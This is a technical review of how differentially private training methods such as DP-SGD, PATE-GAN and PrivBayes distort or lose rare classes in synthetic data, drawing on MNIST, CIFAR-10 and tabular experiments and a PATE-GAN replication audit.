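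A more basic objection to the early studies is that they reused settings tuned for non-private training, and that proper tuning would remove the disparity. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) tested this on six datasets, mostly at ε = 5. On MNIST with about 90% of the 8s removed, DP-SGD had a wider gap between 2s and 8s than non-private training at every setting except those where the non-private model was itself poor. Tuning for the private model raised overall accuracy but did not significantly narrow that gap. It did help on some other datasets, and on one it eliminated the accuracy disparity. The remedy of Esipova and colleagues narrowed the digit gap when Demelius and colleagues tuned it, but not with the untuned settings, and it made no significant difference on several datasets.

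### PATE: teachers that have never seen the class

PATE, short for private aggregation of teacher ensembles, adds noise to votes instead of gradients. The hospital would split its data into k separate slices and train a non-private model, called a teacher, on each. The teachers then vote on the label for each new example. The software adds random noise to the vote counts and passes only the winning label to another model, the student. A patient with one scan is in only one slice, so her presence can change at most one teacher's vote, and the noise only has to hide that vote.

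In PATE-GAN, the version for generators, the teachers are discriminators, and each one classifies a generated scan as real or fake. The student is also a discriminator, trained on the noisy labels from the teachers, and the generator trains against it.

Splitting the data among teachers puts rare classes at a disadvantage. Suppose the hospital uses 100 teachers with 100 scans each. The chance that a particular teacher receives none of the 50 scans of the rare disease is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, so about 60 teachers have no example of the disease in their training data. If the generator produces a perfect scan of the disease, and those 60 teachers classify it as fake while the other 40 classify it as real, the vote is 60 to 40 against the scan before any noise is added.

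Using fewer teachers gives each one more rare scans but makes the vote more fragile. PATE-GAN uses Laplace noise, a random number centred on zero whose average size equals its scale b. With such noise on both counts, the chance that it reverses a vote won by a margin of m is

½ · e^(−m/b) · (1 + m/(2b)).

At b = 20, where each vote uses ε = 0.1 of the privacy budget, noise flips a 90-to-10 vote about 3% of the time. With ten teachers, it flips a 9-to-1 vote about 40% of the time, little better than a coin toss, for common and rare classes alike. *On the Fairness Impacts of Private Ensembles Models* (2023) uses this flipping probability to analyze unfairness in PATE, and identifies the number of teachers as one of the settings that directly affect it. *Differential Privacy and Fairness in Decisions and Learning Tasks* (2022), a survey, also notes that votes from larger ensembles withstand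 the noise better. *A Fairness Analysis on Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles* (Tran, Dinh and colleagues, 2021) shows that PATE can create accuracy gaps between groups.

A little noise may help a rare class that the teachers would otherwise reject. When the teachers wrongly vote 60 to 40 against a good diseased scan, noise at b = 20 reverses the result about 28% of the time. This could partly explain why PATE-GAN sometimes does better with a weak privacy guarantee than with none.

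The student trains only on generated scans, so it learns what a real diseased scan looks like only if the generator produces something close to one. If the generator starts out producing only healthy scans, the teachers have no diseased scans to vote on, and the student learns nothing about the disease from them, even if some teachers were trained on many examples of it.

PATE-GAN's training loop, in which teachers label generated images for a student, may matter more than how the data is split among the teachers. In *DP-SGD vs PATE*, Ganev (2021) suspects that PATE-GAN produced no 8s when the training data contained only 500 of them because the teachers did not pass examples of 8 to the student as real. The 8s were still absent with 100 teachers, when each teacher had about five of them among some 450 images. Almost every teacher had therefore seen an 8, so teachers without any 8s cannot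 fully explain the failure. Five examples may be too few for a teacher to learn from, or the generator may never have produced an 8 for the teachers to label.

### Noisy counts: records from empty cells

Graphical models learn from noisy tables of counts. In PrivBayes, as Ganev and colleagues describe it, the noise is also Laplace noise, which can push a small count below zero. PrivBayes replaces negative results with zero, which inflates small counts, and then rescales the table to add up to one.

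Let c be the true count, L the Laplace noise and x = c + L. For any number x, max(0, x) = x + max(0, −x). The noise averages zero, so the average of x is c. The other term is positive only when the noise falls below −c, and its average is

∫ (t − c) · (1/(2b)) · e^(−t/b) dt, taken from t = c to infinity, which equals (b/2) · e^(−c/b).

The count after the cut-off therefore averages c + (b/2)e^(−c/b). One added record changes one count by 1, so b = 1/ε. (The 2/ε in Vadhan's version allows for swapping one record for another, which changes two counts.) At ε = 0.1, b is 10, and the averages are:

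| True count | Average after the cut-off | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 11.8 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 50.03 | 0.03 |

The noise added to an empty cell is negative half the time, which leaves the cell at zero, and positive the other half, when it averages 10.

*Observations on the Bias of Nonnegative Mechanisms for Differential Privacy* (McGlinchey and Mason, 2021) gives this formula and proves that no method of making Laplace-noised values non-negative removes the bias at every true count. Redrawing the noise until the result is non-negative is worse, because it requires twice the noise scale for the same guarantee. At ε = 0.1, an empty cell would gain 20 records on average instead of 5. Subtracting about 3.5 from every noisy count before the cut-off reduces an empty cell's gain to 3.5, but also lowers every large count by 3.5. *Bias and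 Variance of Post-processing in Differential Privacy* (2020) also traces the bias to the requirement that values be non-negative.

Five extra records per cell add up when a table splits a rare class over many cells. If PrivBayes counted the hospital's rare disease by itself, its count of the 50 scans would average 50.03. Suppose instead that the diagnosis depends on a patient's age band, sex and ward, which together have 1,000 combinations, each with about ten patients who do not have the disease. At least 950 combinations contain no diseased patient, yet at b = 10 each of them gains five diseased patients on average. The table then holds about 5,000 diseased patients, of whom 50 are real. Since PrivBayes draws each synthetic patient's diagnosis from the proportions within a combination, between 25% and 30% of its synthetic patients would have the disease, compared with 0.5% of the real ones.

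Those extra patients appear at about the same rate in every combination, so they nearly erase any real link between the disease and, say, old age. A classifier trained on this data would over-diagnose the disease, so its recall on the rare class might be high even though most of its positive diagnoses were wrong.

Not every small group gains share, because rescaling reverses part of the increase. If 10,000 records fill 100 cells of a table and another 900 cells are empty, the cut-off adds about 4,500 records when b = 10. Rescaling then shrinks every share by nearly a third. A cell with five records still gets a larger share than it had in the real data, but a cell with ten gets a smaller one. Combinations that never or almost never occur gain share, while a small but genuine group can lose it. A high threshold, as in the hospital's table of diagnoses, has the opposite effect.

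The mechanisms lead to these predictions for a rare class under strong privacy:

| Method | Predicted size distortion | Predicted effect on rare-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | No fixed direction. Clipping weakens the rare class and reduces its share; heavy noise makes class shares unrelated to the data, which on average gives a rare class too much. With a class-conditional generator, the user sets the shares. | A larger drop than for common classes, and worst for classes that are hard to learn or split into several modes |
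| PATE | The rare class shrinks and may vanish | A modest drop while most teachers have enough examples, then a complete loss |
| Noisy counts with a cut-off at zero | The rare class grows, especially when the tables split it over many nearly empty cells | Weaker links between the class and its features; precision falls more than recall |

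## Per-class accuracy on balanced image data

DP-SGD puts rare classes at a disadvantage because they supply few gradients. Balanced datasets remove that disadvantage, so if privacy still lowers accuracy more for some classes than others, something else must be the cause. Private image generators are also usually tested on balanced datasets, and the strongest evidence that the accuracy loss is even across classes comes from one of these datasets.

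### Ten digits at three budgets

MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. Its classes are roughly equal in size, ranging from 5,421 training images of 5s to 6,742 of 1s. Dockhorn and colleagues used DP-SGD to train a class-conditional diffusion model on MNIST at each of three values of ε, with δ = 0.00001. The networks have only 1.75 million parameters because smaller models did better in their experiments. They suspect this is because the total noise in DP-SGD grows with the number of parameters.

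The researchers average each image's gradient over several noisy copies, a technique they call noise multiplicity. In one comparison at ε = 1, using 32 copies instead of one raised the downstream classifier's accuracy from 91.7% to 94.4%. The classifier is a convolutional network (CNN, a standard type of image classifier) trained on 60,000 synthetic digits from each model.

These generators are strong by the standards of private training. At ε = 0.2, a CNN trained on their synthetic digits reached 86.3% accuracy, compared with 69.9% for a CNN trained directly on the real images with DP-SGD. Logistic regression did slightly better with direct training, at 83.8% against 81.0%. If privacy reduces accuracy unevenly across classes here, a weak method is probably not the reason.

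These are the accuracies for each digit, in percent. The averages, gaps and drops follow from them by arithmetic.

| Digit | ε = 10 | ε = 1 | ε = 0.2 | Drop from ε = 10 to ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.5 | 95.4 | 81.9 | 16.6 |
| 1 | 98.7 | 98.9 | 96.0 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 98.7 | 96.7 | 80.2 | 18.5 |
| 3 | 98.4 | 96.1 | 82.3 | 16.1 |
| 4 | 99.1 | 96.1 | 87.3 | 11.8 |
| 5 | 99.0 | 97.3 | 85.2 | 13.8 |
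| 6 | 98.2 | 96.6 | 90.7 | 7.5 |
| 7 | 97.7 | 91.3 | 86.9 | 10.8 |
| 8 | 98.1 | 92.3 | 83.2 | 14.9 |
| 9 | 96.1 | 93.2 | 83.5 | 12.6 |
| Average | 98.3 | 95.4 | 85.7 | 12.5 |
| Gap between best and worst digit | 3.0 | 7.6 | 15.8 | |

Dockhorn and colleagues base their claim to cover all modes of the data on this table. They see a roughly similar decline in accuracy for most digits. The exception they note is the digit 1, which is much easier than the others at ε = 0.2. They attribute this to a 1 being just a line, which a classifier can learn to recognise even from noisy images.

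### How even the cost is

Part of their conclusion is clearly right. The lowest figure in the table is 80.2%, so no digit has disappeared, even at ε = 0.2.

The claim that the drops in accuracy are "roughly similar" across classes is harder to defend. Accuracy on real 1s and 2s starts at 98.7% for both, but at ε = 0.2 it falls to 96.0% for the 1s and 80.2% for the 2s. Even without the 1s, which the researchers suggest leaving out, the drops range from 7.5 points for the 6s to 18.5 for the 2s.

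Random variation in the test images cannot explain the gaps in accuracy between digits. The test set has about 1,000 images of each digit, so the standard error is about 1.1 points at 86% accuracy and 0.4 points at 98%. If all ten digits had the same true accuracy, the best and worst would typically differ by about 1.3 points at ε = 10, 2.0 at ε = 1 and 3.4 at ε = 0.2. The actual gaps are two to five times as large.

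Class size does not explain the differences either. The 2s and the 6s have almost the same number of training images (5,958 and 5,918), yet the 2s lost more than twice as much accuracy. The 5s, the smallest class, lost 13.8 points, which is close to the average. The 1s are the largest class and lost the least accuracy, but they outnumber the 7s by only 8%, and the 7s lost four times as much. Some digits evidently lose less accuracy than others under private training because of their shape.

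However, the widening gap between classes is partly a consequence of falling accuracy, because classes that are all near 100% can't differ by much. Comparing error rates avoids this problem. At ε = 10, the worst digit (9) has 4.3 times the error rate of the best (4). At ε = 0.2, again leaving out the 1s, the worst digit (2) has only 2.1 times the error rate of the best (6). By that measure, nine of the ten digits became more alike as privacy tightened. People using the data will probably care more about the number of added mistakes, which is uneven across digits.

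The ranking of the digits also changes from one budget to the next. The worst digit is 9 at ε = 10, 7 at ε = 1 and 2 at ε = 0.2. Between ε = 10 and ε = 1, the 7s lost 6.4 points and the 2s lost 2.0. Between ε = 1 and ε = 0.2, the 7s lost another 4.4 points and the 2s lost another 16.5. Either the budget affects which digits lose the most accuracy, or the ranking is partly due to chance in the particular training run.

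### What a single generator per budget leaves open

The table covers one generator at each budget, so it can't distinguish between those two explanations. A second generator trained on the same images at ε = 0.2, with different random noise, might do badly on 3s instead of 2s.

The table has no row for a generator trained without privacy, so its baseline is the weak guarantee of ε = 10. Because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, privacy can have lowered accuracy at ε = 10 by at most 3.9 points for the 9s, and by less for every other digit.

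A more serious complication is that Dockhorn and colleagues changed other settings along with the budget. At ε = 0.2 they trained with more emphasis on very noisy images, from which a diffusion model learns coarse shapes, than at ε = 1 and 10. They had good reason, since in their comparison at ε = 0.2 this emphasis gave 84.4% accuracy and the mix used at the larger budgets gave only 49.2%. But it means the columns of the table differ in more than the amount of privacy noise. An emphasis on coarse shapes may also favour a digit as simple as 1, though nobody has tested this.

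The choice of sampler has a larger effect than the budget. The averages in the table are within 0.6 points of the accuracies the researchers report for samplers tuned to help the classifier (98.1%, 95.3% and 86.3%). Switching to the sampler tuned for image quality lowers accuracy by 14.4 points at ε = 0.2, more than the average drop of 12.5 points from ε = 10 to ε = 0.2. The researchers do not report that sampler's accuracy by digit, so the extra loss could be spread evenly or fall mostly on a few digits.

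The classifier may also inflate some of the figures by predicting certain classes too often. The 96% on 1s could be partly due to it labeling too many narrow 7s and 9s as 1s, which would also lower the scores for 7s and 9s.

The experiment could not have revealed size distortion because the researchers chose the label of every synthetic digit. MNIST also has no minority class. Its rare groups are unusual ways of writing a digit, and the 18.5-point drop for the 2s could mean that the model lost a style of 2 or slightly blurred every style.

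MNIST is also an easy dataset. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format, average accuracy at ε = 0.2 was 72.3%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, the paper reports that its model could not produce clear objects even at ε = 10. The paper breaks down accuracy by class only for MNIST.

### Private and non-private models of equal accuracy

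If a generator were trained without privacy and stopped early, so that a classifier trained on its images averaged 86%, the gap between the classifier's best and worst digits might also be about 16 points. In that case, privacy would widen the gap in the table by lowering overall accuracy, not by affecting particular digits.

Nobody has run that comparison for the MNIST generators, but Berrada, De and colleagues (2023) ran it for image classifiers in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*. They trained directly on 45,000 CIFAR-10 photographs with balanced classes. Overall accuracy was 93% without privacy and 81% with DP-SGD at ε = 8. Accuracy varied visibly more between classes in the private model than in the 93% model. But when the researchers stopped training a non-private model early, at about 80% overall accuracy, its accuracy on the worst class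 was about the same as the private model's.

Berrada and colleagues also tracked accuracy on cats, the hardest class, throughout training, both without privacy and at ε = 8, 16 and 50. At the same overall accuracy, the private models were at least as accurate on cats as the non-private models, which is evidence that DP-SGD did not harm accuracy on that class in particular. They conclude that the trade-off is between privacy and accuracy, and that closing the accuracy gap between private and non-private models would also narrow the gap between classes.

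This is good evidence that, on balanced data at a weak guarantee, DP-SGD has no special bias against hard classes. It is less reassuring for someone deciding whether to use private training, because a hospital would be choosing between the 93% model and the 81% model, not an early-stopped model that nobody would deploy. If the hardest class loses the most when accuracy falls, patients in that class are harmed most, whatever the mechanism.

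The comparison also stops at ε = 8, where the formal guarantee is weak. At ε = 1, the private classifiers reached only 50% to 55% overall accuracy, and the researchers did not compare them with non-private models of similar accuracy. The result also depends on class balance. When Berrada and colleagues cut the number of cat images to a tenth, the ε = 8 model never predicted a cat.

### Variation between training runs

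Berrada and colleagues also tested whether per-class results are repeatable, which the MNIST table does not show. They trained 50 classifiers at each ε, changing only the random seed. At ε = 8, overall accuracy stayed between 77% and 81%, but accuracy on individual classes varied so much that they could not identify the worst class.

The variation came from how often a classifier used each label. In some runs the classifier correctly labelled only about 45% of the cat images, but about 82% of the images it labelled as cats were cats. Such a model underuses the label "cat" and tends to label cats as something similar, usually dogs, which raises its accuracy on dogs at the expense of cats. In other runs the opposite happened. Non-private models with the same overall accuracy varied much less, so this instability comes from private training rather than lower accuracy.

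Private training could treat two classes equally on average over 50 runs and still badly harm one of them in the run whose generator is released. People who release private synthetic data normally release only one generator, because each additional one uses more of the privacy budget. Generators differ from classifiers, and a user who sets the class sizes removes one source of unequal harm. But noise can still push the synthetic cats closer to dogs, or the dogs closer to cats, and a classifier trained on those images would inherit the error.

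Keeping a running average of the network's parameters during training reduced the variation considerably. Dockhorn and colleagues also do this, which may have made their per-digit figures steadier than those of a typical private classifier.

With this averaging, and over five runs at each budget, Berrada and colleagues found that cats had the lowest accuracy at every ε from 1 to 8. Excluding cats and birds, deer had the lowest accuracy up to about ε = 4, and dogs had the lowest above it. This crossover appeared consistently across seeds and network designs. During ordinary training, by contrast, all classes improved and their ranking stayed the same.

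The change in the accuracy ranking of the MNIST digits could therefore well be real. If so, a developer who measures per-class accuracy at ε = 8 and then releases data at ε = 1 may have focused on the wrong class.

### Private image synthesis in 2025 and 2026

Methods have improved considerably since the MNIST table. *DPImageBench* (2025) compared the main private image generators under the same conditions, using seven sensitive datasets, two public ones and seven measures of image quality and usefulness. It was the first such benchmark to include diffusion models and pre-training on public data, and later studies have adopted its code and evaluation procedure.

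Among methods that use no public data, FETA-Pro, from *From Easy to Hard++* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026), gives the best results. It trains a diffusion model in stages, first on noisy averages of many images from the same class, then on artificial images that match noisy summaries of texture and edges, and finally on the real images with DP-SGD.

Other methods start from a large public model, which is also relevant to protecting rare classes. *DP-SAPF* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from an openly available image generator such as Stable Diffusion, uses noisy measurements to find which parts of the network have the largest gradients on the sensitive images, and adjusts only those parts. The table gives average accuracy for both methods, using the Stable Diffusion 1.5 results for DP-SAPF.

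| Dataset | Classes | FETA-Pro, ε = 1 | FETA-Pro, ε = 10 | DP-SAPF, ε = 1 | DP-SAPF, ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 97.3% | 98.6% | | |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 83.4% | 88.1% | | |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 37.9% | 47.0% | 73.1% | 74.6% |
| CelebA (male or female face) | 2 | 90.0% | 95.2% | 84.2% | 90.2% |
| Camelyon (tissue with or without tumour) | 2 | 84.0% | 84.3% | 72.5% | 79.9% |
| OCTMNIST (retinal scans) | 4 | | | 44.6% | 46.2% |

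The two methods are best compared on CIFAR-10, because DP-SAPF used CelebA and Camelyon images at their original resolution, which makes those tasks harder than in many earlier studies. On CIFAR-10, the public model roughly doubles accuracy at ε = 1. With that model, tightening the budget from ε = 10 to ε = 1 lowers accuracy by only 1.5 points, presumably because the model already learned what objects such as cats look like from public data. The same kind of fine-tuning without privacy reached 82.4%.

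*From Easy to Hard++* also reran the method of Dockhorn and colleagues with its own benchmark code. The method scored 89.2% on MNIST at ε = 1, compared with 95.3% in the original paper. The benchmark uses a larger network and slightly fewer training images, and there may be other differences. The 6-point gap is twice the average drop in accuracy from ε = 10 to ε = 1 in the original per-digit table. Comparisons of per-class drops between papers would be at least as unreliable.

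Both studies report their main results as one average accuracy and one image-quality score for each dataset and budget, without a breakdown by class. The higher the average, the less room there is for a failed class. With ten equal classes, an average of 97.3% means that every class is at least 73% accurate, so FETA-Pro has certainly not lost a digit at ε = 1. On Fashion-MNIST, an average of 83.4% could include one class at zero. On CIFAR-10, an average of 37.9% could include six classes at zero, and an average of 73.1% could include two. Such extreme cases are unlikely, but the published averages do not exclude them.

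The averages do reveal a collapse on OCTMNIST, whose test set contains 250 scans from each of four classes. Gong and colleagues tested DP-SAPF and five competing methods on it with four public models and two budgets, and 18 of the 48 results are exactly 25.0%. Random guessing would give results scattered a point or two either side of 25%, so this many results of exactly 25.0% almost certainly mean that the classifier gave every scan the same label, scoring 100% on one class and zero on the other three. Most of the 18 come from competing methods that fine-tune a public model, but one comes from DP-SAPF itself, at ε = 1 with a public model specialised in realistic photographs.

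FETA-Pro's early stages may also reduce variety within a class. An average of several hundred 2s looks like an ordinary 2, and a rare way of writing the digit barely affects it. Gong and colleagues point out that average images help mainly when many images in a dataset look alike, which is partly why they added the texture stage. The final stage trains on individual images, so it could restore some of the missing styles.

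Other recent work suggests that average accuracy can hide changes in the generated images. *Private Training & Data Generation by Clustering Embeddings* (2025) reports that accuracy on CIFAR-10 did not fall significantly as ε changed, but the variance of the generated images noticeably increased at smaller ε.

*Protecting Sensitive Data in Image Synthesis via PAC-Private Adaptation for Diffusion Models* (2026) compares DP-SGD with training under PAC privacy, a different kind of guarantee. On BloodMNIST, a set of blood-cell images, accuracy with DP-SGD barely changed between ε = 3 and ε = 10. In a separate test, the researchers adapted a model to the faces of 50 celebrities, one at a time. Performance varied substantially between people, but the published scores are averages over all 50.

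Filling this gap would take little work. A study that reports average accuracy already has a predicted label for every test image, so computing accuracy for each class requires no new generator, no further training and none of the privacy budget.

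## Experiments that make one class rare on purpose

Naturally rare classes are often difficult too, so when a private model fails on them, either rarity or difficulty could be the cause. An experimenter can separate the two by removing most of one class from a balanced dataset and retraining. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov did this for classifiers, using the digit 8. Two studies led by Georgi Ganev of University College London did it for generators and also varied ε.

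### One rare digit and two private GANs

In 2021, Ganev discarded MNIST images until every digit had 5,000. In the first series, Ganev then cut the 8s to 1,250 images (25%) or 500 (10%). In the second, Ganev kept 5,000 8s and cut every other digit to 1,250 or 500. In the third, class sizes followed a sliding scale, with the 8s as the smallest or largest class.

Ganev trained two types of generator, DP-WGAN and PATE-GAN, on each version at ε = 0.5, 5 and 15 and without privacy. DP-WGAN is a GAN that uses DP-SGD and was one of the five best entries in a 2018 NIST contest on private synthetic data. Neither type is class-conditional, so the generator has to produce the label along with the image, and the class sizes in the synthetic data depend on what it learned. At each setting, Ganev trained each type five times, drew five synthetic datasets from every trained generator, and fitted a logistic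 regression to each dataset.

The table shows how many points, on average, recall fell below that of a classifier trained on real digits. The average is a root mean square, so large drops count for more, and each digit is weighted by its number of real images.

| Training data | Generator | No privacy | ε = 15 | ε = 5 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | DP-WGAN | 14.3 | 40.8 | 68.3 | 81.7 |
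| | PATE-GAN | 13.2 | 12.9 | 13.4 | 17.3 |
| 1,250 8s, 5,000 of each other digit | DP-WGAN | 14.1 | 40.4 | 66.7 | 82.0 |
| | PATE-GAN | 13.5 | 13.5 | 13.6 | 17.4 |
| 500 8s, 5,000 of each other digit | DP-WGAN | 14.0 | 39.1 | 72.1 | 83.1 |
| | PATE-GAN | 14.4 | 14.1 | 14.1 | 17.5 |
| 5,000 8s, 1,250 of each other digit | DP-WGAN | 29.6 | 57.0 | 79.3 | 82.9 |
| | PATE-GAN | 11.5 | 11.3 | 11.6 | 15.3 |
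| 5,000 8s, 500 of each other digit | DP-WGAN | 51.1 | 58.5 | 73.3 | 81.3 |
| | PATE-GAN | 12.4 | 12.5 | 12.4 | 15.4 |

DP-WGAN did badly even at ε = 15. At ε = 0.5 its recall looked random, and it did as badly on balanced data as on any other version, so the results at that budget don't show how privacy affects rare classes in particular. Ganev found that the smaller classes on the sliding scale lost more recall at ε = 15, but that is a very weak privacy guarantee.

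PATE-GAN was much steadier, with its average drop growing by only three or four points in every row between no privacy and ε = 0.5. Ganev also argues that a little privacy improves PATE-GAN, because the noisy votes keep it from overfitting. The gains in recall are at most half a point, which is weak evidence with five generators per setting. The improvement in class sizes is somewhat clearer.

With 500 8s in the training data, PATE-GAN never produced an 8, at any privacy budget or without privacy. The table barely reflects this because the 8s are 1.1% of the real images and get about 1.1% of the weight. At ε = 5, the average drop is 14.1 points with 500 8s and 13.6 with 1,250. The average error in class sizes doesn't reflect the missing 8s either. It fell to its lowest value for this setting when Ganev raised the number of teachers to 100, but PATE-GAN still produced no 8s.

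### Why the 8s disappeared

PATE-GAN produced 8s when it had 1,250 to learn from and none when it had 500. The networks and privacy budgets were the same, so the 8s disappeared because the training data had fewer of them, and privacy was not necessary for this to happen.

A class's share of the dataset probably matters as well as its absolute size. In the reverse series, nine digits had 500 images each, as few as the vanished 8s, and PATE-GAN still produced all nine, though fewer of each than it should have. Each of those digits made up 5.3% of a dataset of 9,500, while the same number of 8s made up 1.1% of a dataset of 45,500. Since group privacy depends only on the number of records, a loss that depends on the group's share looks like a fault in how the GAN trains. Alternatively, 8s may be harder to generate than other digits. Ganev did not test this by making another digit rare on its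 own.

In the reverse series, cutting nine of the ten digits also cuts the total data, from 50,000 images to 16,250 or 9,500. DP-WGAN's average drop without privacy rose from 14 points to 30 and then 51, but the design cannot separate the effect of uneven classes from the effect of less data.

Both studies also found that the digits resembling an 8 (2, 5 and 9) lost more recall than others with PATE-GAN. In the 2022 study, Ganev and colleagues suggest that privacy may harm any class that looks like a minority class, as well as the minority class itself. This would matter to a hospital, where a rare disease may resemble a common one. But the balanced runs weaken the suggestion, because the same three digits and 8 also lost the most there under PATE-GAN. They lose accuracy because they look like one another, whether or not one of them is rare. Ganev suspects that imbalance magnifies the effect,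 a more modest claim that fits the results better.

### What DP-WGAN does to class sizes

As privacy tightened, PATE-GAN made large classes larger and small ones smaller. DP-WGAN appeared to even them out, but on balanced data at ε = 0.5, the class sizes it produced were off by an average of 1,683 images out of 5,000. A generator that evened out class sizes would have made no error there.

The runs with 500 8s support the same conclusion. DP-WGAN's average error in class size was 1,902 images, whereas ten equal classes of 4,550 images would have given an average error of at most about 1,350. With this much noise, class sizes in the synthetic data depend little on the real ones, so a rare class usually gets too large a share.

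Recall at this budget was no better than guessing, so the extra synthetic 8s were useless for training a classifier, even though their number might suggest that the rare class had done well.

### Census, hospital and shopping records

In the 2022 study, Ganev and colleagues repeated the MNIST experiment and extended it to tabular data, adding PrivBayes, the graphical model that learns from noisy counts. PrivBayes could not handle MNIST because the images have too many pixels.

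They used three tables. Adult contains US census records from 1994, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year; 24% do. The Texas table holds 49,983 hospital discharges, of which 19.5% followed a stay of a week or longer. Purchases records which of 108 products each of 152,369 shoppers bought, with the shoppers sorted into 20 purchasing styles. The smallest style has 1.5% as many shoppers as the largest. The researchers left these class sizes unchanged, but in additional experiments on Adult and Texas they set one sex's share of the records to 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% or 50%. In those experiments they also balanced the outcomes within each sex, so in Adult half of the women and half of the men were high earners.

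The budgets ran from ε = 0.01 to 100 on Adult and Texas, and were 0.1 and 10 on Purchases. This is what happened to group sizes as ε fell:

| Generator | Two classes (Adult, Texas) | 20 classes (Purchases) | One sex made rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrivBayes | Gap narrows | Gap narrows | Gap narrows, most where it was widest |
| DP-WGAN | Sizes roughly right above ε = 0.1 | Sizes less accurate | Sizes roughly right above ε = 0.1, random at or below it |
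| PATE-GAN | Gap widens, except on Texas at ε = 0.01 | Gap widens more than with the others, even without privacy | Gap widens until the rare sex almost disappears |

The researchers call the narrowing a "Robin Hood" effect and the widening a "Matthew" effect, after the biblical line that those who have will be given more. PrivBayes and PATE-GAN behave as expected from the noisy counts and teacher votes they use.

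PrivBayes gave the minority class a larger share of the synthetic data, yet classifiers trained on that data still lost more precision on the minority class than on the majority as ε fell. Extra synthetic records of a group do not help if they no longer resemble the group. Classifiers trained on data from PATE-GAN, which gave the minority class a smaller share, also lost more precision on the minority class.

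On Adult and Texas, the minority class's recall fell at first for most generators as privacy tightened, then rose again below ε = 0.1. Ganev and colleagues attribute this to the synthetic data becoming more random. A classifier trained on such data will sometimes predict the rare class for many people, so recall alone would make the most heavily distorted data look like an improvement.

On Purchases, classifiers trained on PrivBayes records recognised the 20 styles far better than those trained on records from either GAN, and better than private classifiers trained directly on the real records. Classifiers trained on GAN data lost a lot of recall on the smaller styles even when the GANs were trained without differential privacy.

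### Making one sex rare

The experiments on sex contain the clearest relationship between rarity and privacy in either study, although it concerns private classifiers trained directly on the real Adult records, not generators. The question is how weak the guarantee can be while women still lose more accuracy than men:

| Women's share of the records | Women lose more accuracy than men at |
|---|---|
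| 50% | ε of 0.1 or less |
| 25% | ε of 1 or less |
| 10% | ε of 1 or less |
| 5% | ε of 10 or less |
| 1% | ε of 100 or less |

Rarer groups are disproportionately harmed even at weaker privacy guarantees. Because the researchers chose the shares, this trend cannot be due to another difference between rare and common groups. Rarity is not the only cause, though, since the first row shows that women lost more accuracy than men under strong privacy even when their numbers were equal. Without privacy, accuracy was higher for women than for men at every share, so the rarer group is not always the harder one.

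Classifiers trained on synthetic data also tended to lose more accuracy on the rare sex, and to lose more the rarer that sex was. This held whether the generator had increased or reduced the group's share.

PATE-GAN produced almost no records of the rare sex when that sex was under 10% of Adult or under 25% of Texas, at every ε except 0.01. Yet at ε below 10, classifiers trained on its data were more accurate for both sexes than private classifiers trained on the real records. This is probably because the classifiers were not predicting sex. If education and working hours are linked to income in a similar way for men and women, a classifier trained mostly on men's records can still do well on women, but it cannot learn to predict a class that is missing from its training data.

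So losing a group defined by an attribute may do little harm to a prediction task, but much more to a researcher who wants to study that group. At ε of 0.1 or less, PATE-GAN's data had a further defect for such a researcher, because it contained a link between sex and the outcome that the experimenters had deliberately removed from the training data.

In the last set of runs, Ganev and colleagues divided the records by age, sex and race together into 16 to 27 small groups, depending on the dataset and the share of the rarer sex. Accuracy fell for nearly every group. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had described private classifiers as making the poor poorer, but Ganev and colleagues conclude that with synthetic data "everybody gets poorer". The few groups whose accuracy did not fall were small, and their accuracy varied a lot from run to run, so chance could explain these exceptions.

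The researchers conclude overall that smaller groups had larger or more variable losses, so the phrase does not mean that every group lost equally. They also left out any group with fewer than 25 records, which at ε = 0.1 excludes the groups that the privacy guarantee makes nearly undetectable. The losses they did measure come mostly from the generators.

### Replicating PATE-GAN

PATE-GAN's steady performance at ε = 0.5 is valid evidence only if the software added as much noise as the guarantee requires. In *The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN*, Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) tested six public implementations, three of them by members of the original PATE-GAN team. None reproduced the original paper's accuracy, and all six leaked more information than their stated ε allowed.

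To measure leakage, the researchers repeatedly trained each implementation with and without one record and measured how often an attacker could tell from the synthetic data whether the record had been included. At a nominal ε of 1, the attacker did far better than the guarantee permits. The researchers then searched the code and found 19 privacy violations. Two implementations had no teachers, only one discriminator that saw all the data. In another, an indexing error gave every teacher the same slice of the records and left the rest unused, and a fourth let every teacher see all the data.

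Both of Ganev's studies of rare classes predate this audit. If their PATE-GAN code had similar faults, the real ε is larger than the stated one, and some of PATE-GAN's advantage over DP-WGAN comes from weaker protection. Also, none of the six implementations in the replication did well on MNIST, and the two without teachers did best, which is hard to reconcile with the steady recall in the 2021 table. The missing 8s are a more reliable result, because they were missing without privacy too.

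The replication also included a much rarer class than any in the earlier experiments: the 492 fraudulent transactions (0.17%) in a dataset of 284,807 credit-card transactions. The researchers scored each classifier by how often it ranks a random fraud above a random genuine transaction, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The original paper reported 0.874 at ε = 1. Three of the six implementations scored exactly 0.500 with all twelve types of classifier, which almost certainly means their synthetic data contained only one class. The other three scored 0.517, 0.630 and 0.736.

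One of the implementations that scored 0.500 can be given the exact number of frauds in the real data and told to generate that many, which raised its score to 0.876. On the other three tables, where the rarer class makes up 6% to 20% of the records, this option helped only slightly in two cases and hurt in the third. For a class as rare as fraud, most of the failure came from the generator not producing any examples, and the examples it made on request were useful.

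This implementation is one of those without teachers, so the result is little evidence of what PATE-GAN could do under a real privacy guarantee. Using the exact number of frauds also violates privacy. A private count would use little of the privacy budget, since at ε = 0.1 the noise would change a count of several hundred by about 10 on average.

In the two studies of rare classes, the generators determined the labels. This design is right for measuring size distortion, but when recall on the 8s falls, it can't show whether the generator made too few 8s or bad ones. Only a generator that lets the user set the number of 8s could separate these causes.

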